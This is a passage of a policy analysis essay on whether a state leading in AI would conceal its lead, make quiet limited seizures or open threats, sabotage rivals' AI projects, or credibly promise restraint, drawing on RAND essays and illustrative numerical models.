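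Nobody can test this against past cases, because no state has ever had a monopoly on AGI. Still, there are sensible reasons to doubt that a war would happen. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might fail to eliminate the rival's programme. A government also seems unlikely to go to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But the same paper notes that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and argues that a state might take a similar risk if its rival's AI was evidently going through an intelligence explosion. A state leading in AI would therefore most want to hide evidence of an intelligence explosion.

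If Burdette and Demelash are right that the leader is the more likely attacker, fear of attack gives it less reason to hide its lead than MAIM suggests, and the states trailing it may need secrecy more than it does. A leader planning an attack would still want to hide its preparations.

The protection secrecy gives also depends on the kind of attack. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the leader came to dominate it. A missile strike would have a 0.5 chance of stopping the leader's project, but the rival would lose 20 to retaliation. The strike is worthwhile only if the rival thinks the project is more than 40 per cent likely to lead to domination. A covert cyberattack might have only a 0.1 chance of success but bring a loss of just 1, so it is worthwhile if the rival puts that likelihood above 10 per cent. If secrecy keeps the rival's estimate at 20 per cent, it prevents the missile strike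 but not the cyberattack.

Secrecy could also raise the estimate. Sarah Kreps, writing in the RAND collection, thinks the period before AGI is the most dangerous, when governments don't know what their rivals have or intend. A rival that discovered a hidden data centre would probably assume the worst. Mueller, by contrast, includes concealment and deception among the ways to protect AI projects from attack. They could both be right, because hiding a facility's exact location is much less alarming than hiding its existence.

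### What can rivals see?

Data centres are the hardest part of an AI lead to hide. Advanced models need huge ones, which take up land and use a great deal of cooling and electricity. Hendrycks and his co-authors think satellites would easily spot a government compound built to develop superintelligence. But outsiders can't tell much about what happens inside such sites. Miles Brundage, also in the RAND collection, doubts that visible signs alone could show whether a data centre's computing power is for civilian or military use.

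AI companies also disclose a lot about their models. They publish test results, and many release new models with a system card that describes the model's abilities and the risks the company found. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. A government trying to keep such a capability secret would probably not have wanted that announcement. But companies have good reasons to make such announcements, because they need customers and investors and have promised to disclose certain risks.

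A model that a company hasn't released is much less visible, as are new research methods and military uses of AI. In Winter-Levy's example, rivals might not notice if the United States used AI to get more out of intelligence it was already collecting. But if it filled the oceans with sensors or built an enormous missile shield, they could watch the construction and respond.

The parts of a lead that are easiest to hide are therefore probably not enough to disarm a nuclear rival. Better analysis might find mobile launchers, but the state would still need weapons to destroy them and defences against any it missed. Aschenbrenner would reply that the first superintelligent systems might win through hacking alone, before anyone had built much with them. If he is right, a state could hide a decisive lead for a time in a few ordinary-looking data centres.

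Even then, the secret might not last. Delaney doubts that American AI companies will have good enough security to stop China from following their technical progress. He thinks China could still be caught off guard by an unexpected breakthrough, or because its leaders wrongly believe the American approach won't work. In the second case, China would have seen the evidence but misread it, without the United States hiding anything.

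### How large is the lead now?

By most recent estimates, the best Chinese models are six to nine months behind the best American ones. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at about six and a half months across dozens of tests. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an estimate of six to seven months from the research organisation Epoch AI, which compared GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The gap could grow to nine months because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American companies have improved their defences against distillation.

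Most leading Chinese companies release their best models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models were generally three to six months behind closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware. A capability in a public American model may therefore be available to almost everyone within a year.

Other reports suggest a smaller gap. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference in performance at about 3 per cent. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, describes Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as practically equal to Anthropic's most advanced model. In a test run for the article, seven models built a website for an imaginary coffee shop, and most of the sites worked perfectly. The site cost $11.91 to build with Kimi K3 and $48.99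 with Anthropic's Fable 5.

These results are useful to someone who needs a website, but they are weak evidence of which country has the strongest AI, because a test on which most models get full marks is too easy to separate them. On a broader index that Tom's Hardware cites, the best public American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47. These scores depend on which tests the index includes, so the estimates in months are easier to interpret.

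Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks many Americans ignore such evidence. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes people in Washington who take China's engineers, electricity or popular open models as signs that it is about to win, even though evaluations keep showing Chinese models months behind. If an openly measured lead is this easy to misjudge, a rival could also badly overestimate or underestimate a partly hidden one.

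A gap of six to nine months is shorter than the one to three years that Aschenbrenner thinks would be decisive, though it could be enough in a very fast intelligence explosion. The United States also has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China, according to 80,000 Hours. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run far more copies. All these estimates rely on models that outsiders can test, so they would miss a much better model that a company was keeping to itself.

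### Does the lead belong to a company or a state?

The estimates also compare companies' products rather than what the two governments can do. In the United States, private companies make many of the most important decisions about AI. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could control or effectively use an AGI built by an American company. He describes China's AI industry as more centrally controlled, which might help Beijing use a slightly weaker model more effectively.

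A government also needs time to turn a good model into military power. Fearon's example is an AI system with a brilliant plan for a swarm of drones. Somebody still has to build the factories, train the crews and settle thousands of small disputes about how to use the drones. A company could be a year ahead while its government had gained almost nothing from the lead, and a rival might catch up before that changed.

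To hide a lead completely, the American government would have to persuade a company to keep its best model off the market, at great expense, and keep its employees from talking. It could much more easily let the company sell the model and hide what the armed forces were doing with it. Rivals would then know roughly how good American AI was, but not which of their networks the armed forces had already used it to break into.

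## Would an AI leader prefer quiet, limited seizures to open threats?

Nobody seems to have tested whether Altman's finding about land would hold for a state that leads in AI. The case for expecting it to is an inference, which joins his finding to Green and Long's work on secret capabilities. It needs four premises:

1. Other states will give in to a threat only if the AI leader shows them the capability behind it.
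2. Showing the capability would harm the leader.
3. The leader can make a limited seizure without showing the capability.
4. The leader can get what it wants in limited pieces.

If all four are true, an AI leader has good reason to take things quietly rather than demand them. But this is only a comparison of seizures with threats, and the leader could also wait, bargain or leave its rivals alone.

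### Does a threat require the leader to show its AI?

Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* divides the capabilities AI might provide into public and covert ones. A public capability, such as a nuclear arsenal, still works when rivals know about it, so a threat may be enough to make them back down. Covert capabilities, like Green and Long's clandestine ones, lose their value once rivals know about them, so their owner can gain from them only by using them. Pimpale's example is a drone swarm that an AI company has hidden from the government, and undiscovered flaws in a rival's software would be another.

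The premise is weaker for a general lead in AI, because rivals may believe in the lead without a demonstration. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. The writers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A government with such a reputation might not need to prove much. It could also show what its AI can do while hiding how the AI does it, as Holmes recommends for weapons. For example, it might disable a mock power grid in front of foreign observers.

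Threats might fail even if everyone believed them. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares conflicts between great powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the prize. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more. He therefore expects AGI to give its owner only limited coercive leverage over a nuclear-armed state on issues that state considers important.

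Fearon's argument gives an AI leader a reason to avoid threats that is unrelated to secrecy. It also implies a limit on what the leader can safely seize from a nuclear power, since a rival that would outbid the leader over a demand might also outbid it over a seizure.

### Would showing the lead do any harm?

Revealing a software flaw would let the target fix it, but a general lead in AI is harder to counter. Revealing such a lead would hurt the leader mostly by frightening other states.

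In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that much of the danger comes from the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A leader that advertised its AI to make its threats credible would strengthen that expectation. In his essay in the RAND collection, Mueller advises a leading state not to oversell AGI's military and coercive potential. He concedes that the American government has little control over this, because companies that want investment have a strong incentive to oversell it.

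Open demands can also make the target more stubborn. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a study of how AI models play out the dispute over Greenland, remarks that continued US talk of acquiring the island can raise distrust, harden resistance and make compromise more difficult. That remark is a comment on the real dispute, not a result of the experiment, so it adds only a little to the evidence from actual threats.

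But states sometimes gain by revealing what their weapons can do. An article in War on the Rocks argues that selective disclosure can lead a rival to doubt its own weapons and waste money on the wrong ones. It cites the American unveiling of the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft as a success. An AI leader might similarly show enough hacking ability to make a rival spend heavily on rebuilding thousands of military networks.

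The comparison with stealth aircraft is weaker if the rival could soon catch up. The Soviet Union had no quick way to copy stealth aircraft, whereas the best Chinese AI models are less than a year behind the best American ones. Demonstrating a new AI capability might show Chinese engineers what was worth building. But if they would have built it within a year anyway, the United States would lose little by revealing it. A short lead therefore makes secrecy less valuable, which weakens the case for quiet seizure.

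### Would a small seizure keep the lead hidden?

A state leading in AI could land marines on a disputed islet without revealing anything about its AI. But if the marines could have taken the islet without AI, the state's lead hasn't contributed much. The more the operation depends on AI, for example to blind the defender's radar, the more the defender can learn about that AI by studying how its defenses failed.

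Cyber operations are easier to hide. Fearon points out that when a military system fails, its owner may not know whether an enemy broke in or the system was faulty. American law also gives a president some room to act quietly. According to Patell and Guest, the president must normally tell the intelligence committees of Congress about a covert action before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can tell only eight senior members, or give no notice beforehand and explain later "in a timely fashion". Congress and the White House have interpreted that phrase differently.

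Mueller thinks limited actions are harder to deter than major wars because they can look safer, less expensive and easier to conceal. He also warns that small conflicts can grow, and advises states against secret preventive operations unless they are ready for exposure or escalation.

A seizure can strengthen a rival's fears even if it reveals no technology, because it is evidence of what the leader wants. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that the leader wants to dominate it, and that a leader with that aim would seize a certain islet with probability 0.6, while a leader with modest aims would do so with probability 0.2. After a seizure, the rival should raise its estimate from 15 to about 35 per cent. Suppose it also thinks that a leader seeking domination would issue an ultimatum with the same probability of 0.6, but a leader with modest aims would do so with a probability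 of only 0.1. An ultimatum should then raise the estimate from 15 to about 51 per cent.

The rival also has to judge whether the leader's AI could achieve domination. Suppose the rival puts the chance at 50 per cent while the lead is hidden and 90 per cent once the leader has shown it.

| What the leader does | Chance it wants domination | Chance it could achieve it | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
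| Nothing yet | 15% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Seizes the islet without revealing its lead | 35% | 50% | 17% |
| Seizes the islet and reveals its lead | 35% | 90% | 31% |
| Shows its lead and issues an ultimatum | 51% | 90% | 46% |

In the earlier example of preventive attack, a covert cyberattack on the leader's AI project became worthwhile above 10 per cent and a missile strike above 40. With these numbers, either the quiet seizure or the ultimatum would make the cyberattack worthwhile, but only the ultimatum would make the missile strike worthwhile.

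The numbers are invented, and they rest partly on the assumption that an ultimatum is a stronger sign of large ambitions than a seizure. That is doubtful, because states made at least as many territorial demands as land grabs in the last century. If the two were equally strong signs, an ultimatum backed by a display of AI would produce the same 31 per cent as a seizure that revealed the lead. Seizing the islet would then have an advantage only if it kept the lead hidden.

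### What could an AI leader take?

As with other gains, an AI leader could take some of what it might want but would need its rivals to give it the rest. The following sorting is an inference from that distinction.

| Aim | Can the leader take it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A disputed islet | Yes | The defender may fight to get it back |
| A rival's data | Yes | The rival may have good security |
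| A delay to a rival's AI project | Yes, for a while | The rival repairs the damage |
| Ice or metals on the Moon | Yes, if it gets there first | Extraction is expensive, and other states may object |
| A lasting halt to a rival's AI programme | Only by brute force | The rival has to go on complying |
| Inspections of a rival's data centres | No | The rival has to let the inspectors in |
| Nuclear disarmament | Only by destroying the weapons | Surviving weapons could be used in retaliation |

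The Moon is an unusual case because nobody holds its resources yet. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming sovereignty there, but a 2015 American law lets US companies own what they extract. A country with far better robots could take the most accessible ice near the lunar south pole before others arrived. This would not be a fait accompli in the usual sense, because no state would lose anything it already had, but latecomers would still have to decide whether to accept it or start a fight.

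Delaying a rival's AI project is probably the most valuable aim a leader could pursue without the rival's consent. But the leader would have to sabotage the project repeatedly. Suppose each act of sabotage sets the rival back six months and has a 20 per cent chance of exposure. A three-year delay would require six operations, and the chance that all six stay secret is about 26 per cent. The real chance could be lower, because engineers who see several strange failures will start looking for a saboteur.

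The rival can also retaliate in kind. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, although both would grow faster without sabotage. Root finds that repeating the game makes the competition worse, even though repetition often makes cooperation easier in a prisoner's dilemma. Powerful new weapons and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes also make it worse. Cooperation becomes more plausible when the model includes dangers that both countries share, such as losing control of AI. As with any such model, the result depends on the chosen payoffs.

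Mutual sabotage would probably suit the state that is behind. Mueller compares that state to a chess player who trades a rook for the opponent's queen. An AI leader has more valuable projects to lose, so it should be wary of making sabotage normal.

### Getting what only a rival can give

To stop rivals from ever catching up, a leader would usually need inspections as well as their promise to stop. In the RAND collection, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why governments would resist inspections. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about the country's tanks and aircraft. But to check how a government uses AI, they might need to see its algorithms, training data and plans for them, which could reveal military weaknesses and commercial secrets. Military and civilian versions of an AI system may also be nearly identical.

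The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is a rough precedent. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear activities and carry out inspections. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because it would have had to accept controls while the Americans still had bombs, and tested its own bomb in 1949. The United States failed to win inspections by bargaining during its monopoly, although it had few bombs at first and never threatened to use them to force Soviet agreement.

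Pimpale suggests that countries could gain a decisive advantage through a treaty, without explicit violence. They might jointly run an international AI project and punish any member that developed AI outside it. The members would have to consent, so a leader seeking such a treaty would need to offer them something, such as a share of the benefits.

The premise that a leader can get what it wants in pieces is therefore true of some useful gains, such as repeatedly slowing a rival down. But the gain that would matter most in a race is the rival's agreement to stop, which a leader can't quietly take.

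### What if the leader is overwhelmingly strong?

A challenger keeps a fait accompli small because it wants to avoid war. A state that could win a war at almost no risk would have less reason to limit what it seizes. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a state with a decisive strategic advantage could forcibly stop every other AI programme. This would be brute force, which would require neither a threat nor a series of small seizures.

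Strength doesn't always lead a state to take everything, though. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War as his example of a decisive lead. Yet the American-led coalition stopped after liberating Kuwait and left Saddam Hussein in power. It had promised only to liberate Kuwait, its Arab members didn't want to conquer Iraq, and President George H. W. Bush didn't want to occupy it. Overwhelming strength can remove the military reason for limited aims and still leave political ones in place. Those political reasons didn't hold forever, since the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and overthrew Saddam.

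Nuclear weapons do not reliably deter small seizures. In slides for NSI (2018), an American research company, Altman argues that a state can credibly deter brute force and still fail to deter faits accomplis. Few governments would believe that China or the United States would start a nuclear war over a reef. In his essay, Fearon also allows that the first state to exploit AGI on the battlefield might be able to seize "marginal territory" from a nuclear power, depending on how much each side cared about it. He thinks this could happen with land that people value for nationalist reasons.

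The argument for limited seizures therefore applies best to a leader strong enough to take something but still afraid of a major war. Such a leader can also misjudge its rival. Altman thinks a miscalculated fait accompli by Russia or China is probably the most likely way for a war to start between the United States and either country.

### Should the leader act now or wait?

A state that is pulling ahead can often get more by waiting, while one whose lead is shrinking has reason to act. Hastey's model shows why a rising state might accept small concessions for a time, and the earlier calculation of how much a challenger can keep also favors waiting. In that calculation, a defender with a 0.6 chance of recovering its loss let go of anything worth up to about 6.7. If the leader's growing strength cuts that chance to 0.3, the limit rises to 13.3, so the leader could take twice as much by waiting,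 provided the defender knew about the leader's strength.

A state whose lead is shrinking has a reason to act soon, though it may have better reasons not to. Pimpale argues that a state willing to use a decisive advantage would have a strong incentive to take the first one available, because rivals might catch up before a better one appeared. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, some American officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could retaliate effectively. President Dwight Eisenhower rejected a nuclear war because of the number of people it would kill.

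Timing also depends on how quickly the leader could turn better AI into military power. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, estimates that a state with a sufficient lead would still need two to five years before it could carry out a disarming nuclear strike. An early seizure would warn rivals when they had the most time to respond. A leader planning such a strike would do better to look harmless during those years.

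Vaynman and Volpe expect uncertainty about the size and duration of even a temporary lead to discourage dramatic attempts to change the world order. This seems right for a bid to dominate everyone else. But a small seizure isn't a dramatic attempt, and a state that doesn't know how long its lead will last may want to gain something while it can.

A country can also gain ground in one area while losing it in another. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one state could impose absolute control. A leader might be pulling further ahead in research but about to lose the use of a software flaw because its rival is replacing its computers. It would then have reason to steal data through the flaw this week and leave a disputed islet alone for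 years.

### Can a leader promise restraint?

The leader could also decide not to exploit its lead. Patell and Guest define restraint as a decision by the United States not to threaten its adversaries' survival, even if AI made that easy. They recommend considering restraint out of self-interest, because a rival that feels safe is less likely to launch a preventive attack. The difficulty they identify is getting rivals to believe a promise of restraint.

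The United States would have to keep today's promises even after becoming far more powerful. Penalties for breaking them that look large now might then be trivial, especially if AI had also made the country much richer. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which leaders' aims change because new people take office or because the same people become more ambitious once domination looks possible. So even if a president's promise is sincere, a rival may learn little from it about what the United States would do a decade later.

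Doing something expensive is a poor way for an AI leader to prove it is peaceful, though governments often prove their sincerity this way. A state that plans to dominate its rivals has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack than a state that doesn't, so it would gladly spend just as much to look peaceful. Its rivals therefore couldn't tell which kind of state they faced.

A penalty for breaking the promise works better, but only if it is at least as large as the gain from breaking it. For example, an aggressive leader that would gain 100 by dominating its rivals and lose 30 in reputation would make the promise, wait until it was strong enough, and then break it. Patell and Guest doubt that reputation alone would be enough of a penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other governments might have little power to punish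 a dominant state.

They suggest adding a material penalty through escrow. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Suppose the United States would lose 80 this way. Together with the 30 in reputation, the penalty would be 110, more than the gain of 100. A very powerful United States might try to capture the chips, but it would have to do so at the same moment it attacked its rival, before the host could destroy them.

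Patell and Guest also propose building weapons that can't fire first, such as missiles that don't work inside a rival's borders. The rival would have to verify that nobody could remove the restriction and that the United States had no unrestricted missiles elsewhere. They consider both this and escrow speculative and far outside current policy.

A rival may doubt that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy other countries. A U.S. promise of restraint then only has to reduce the rival's fear enough to make a preventive attack look unwise. If the rival expects to catch up in five years, the promise only has to last about that long.

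### What would one small seizure do to the promise?

Taking an islet wouldn't break a promise of restraint as Patell and Guest define it, because it wouldn't threaten any country's survival. But it could damage the reputation that makes the promise believable. In the escrow example, suppose the seizure cut the value of the leader's reputation from 30 to 10. The penalty for domination would fall to 90, below the gain of 100, and the promise would no longer restrain an aggressive leader. A seizure worth very little could therefore undo a much more valuable reassurance. These numbers are more precise than any real estimate could be, since nobody can measure a reputation this way.

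The damage would also depend on what the leader seized and when. If it had claimed an islet for fifty years before taking it in a local clash, rivals might learn little about its other plans. If it had left the islet alone until its AI pulled ahead, they would have some evidence that its aims had grown with its power, as the type shift problem predicts. Sabotaging a rival's AI project would do more damage than either, because it would affect the rival's ability to defend itself later.

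Mueller argues that reputations in international politics change slowly and that foreign governments can nearly always find something that confirms their suspicions. A leader that its rivals already distrust may therefore conclude that seizing one more islet won't affect its reputation. But Mueller also expects rivals to believe actions over words when the two conflict, so a leader that hopes to change its reputation has to be careful about even small actions.

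A secret seizure doesn't weaken the credibility of the leader's promise of restraint until somebody discovers it. After that, the rival will wonder what else the leader has hidden. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could make restraint more credible by tightening the rules on covert action, for instance by replacing "a timely fashion" with a fixed deadline.

### Is an island a good model for AI?

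Like the territorial disputes that Altman studied, AI rivalry has plenty of grey areas. States haven't agreed on how much spying, copying or interference with an AI project would justify an attack, so the leading state could do a good deal without clearly giving a rival grounds to attack.

An advantage in AI also differs substantially from a disputed islet because it might grow by itself if AI systems speed up AI research. Most disputed islets don't help their owner take the next one, except perhaps as a base. A defender that would accept the loss of an islet might fight over a small change in relative AI capability because it expects the change to become a large one.

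Motives also differ. Altman and Lee describe officers and leaders who seek publicity. A secret theft of data would give them none, so they might prefer a public ultimatum to an operation that nobody would hear about for thirty years.

The record also offers little evidence about bids for domination. Kofman argues in War on the Rocks that a conquest of Taiwan or the Baltic states would be nothing like a typical fait accompli, and this applies even more strongly to an attempt to subdue every rival. At most, the land grabs are evidence of how an AI leader might pursue small gains.

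AI could make even small seizures harder. Fearon guesses that once several states have AGI, it will favour defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves when they cross open ground, though he credits early use of drones with helping Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. A defender with cheap drones and well-controlled mines could make an islet dangerous to approach even without a large garrison. An AI leader might then have more opportunities for quiet gains online and fewer on land.

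None of the RAND essays compares seizures with threats as alternatives for an AI leader. Fearon considers what AGI could help a state conquer or extort, and Mueller considers how to prevent attacks on AI projects. Their arguments make some parts of the four-premise case more plausible, but neither Fearon nor Mueller claims that an AI leader would prefer the fait accompli.

### When would each course make sense?

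A quiet seizure suits a leader when it can take and keep what it wants, the rival wouldn't go to war over it, and the advantage the leader would use will soon disappear. Stealing data through a software flaw meets all three conditions. Seizing an islet meets fewer, because everyone can see whose troops are there, and the AI lead may not help much unless the defender knows about it.

A threat makes more sense when the leader needs another government's cooperation and can reveal the capability behind the threat without losing it. It is more likely to work against a country without nuclear protection, and when the demand is modest. For example, the leader might press a small country to stop hosting a rival's data centre. A threat meant to halt a major power's AI programme would probably have to come with a good offer. Delaney describes one possible arrangement, in which the United States and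 China increase their AI capabilities slowly together and each can still sabotage the other if it races ahead.

Restraint makes sense for a leader whose advantage is growing but whose AI projects are still easy to attack. Seizing an islet now would gain it little, and it could lose a great deal if its rivals panicked and attacked those projects. Restraint also helps a leader that will eventually want inspections or a treaty, because its rivals would have to trust it enough to agree.

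However, a government may combine approaches, with its intelligence agency still stealing secrets while its diplomats promise restraint. Because governments largely accept spying, the promise might survive if the rival discovered the theft, but this would be less likely if the rival learned that the agency had also been sabotaging its AI project.
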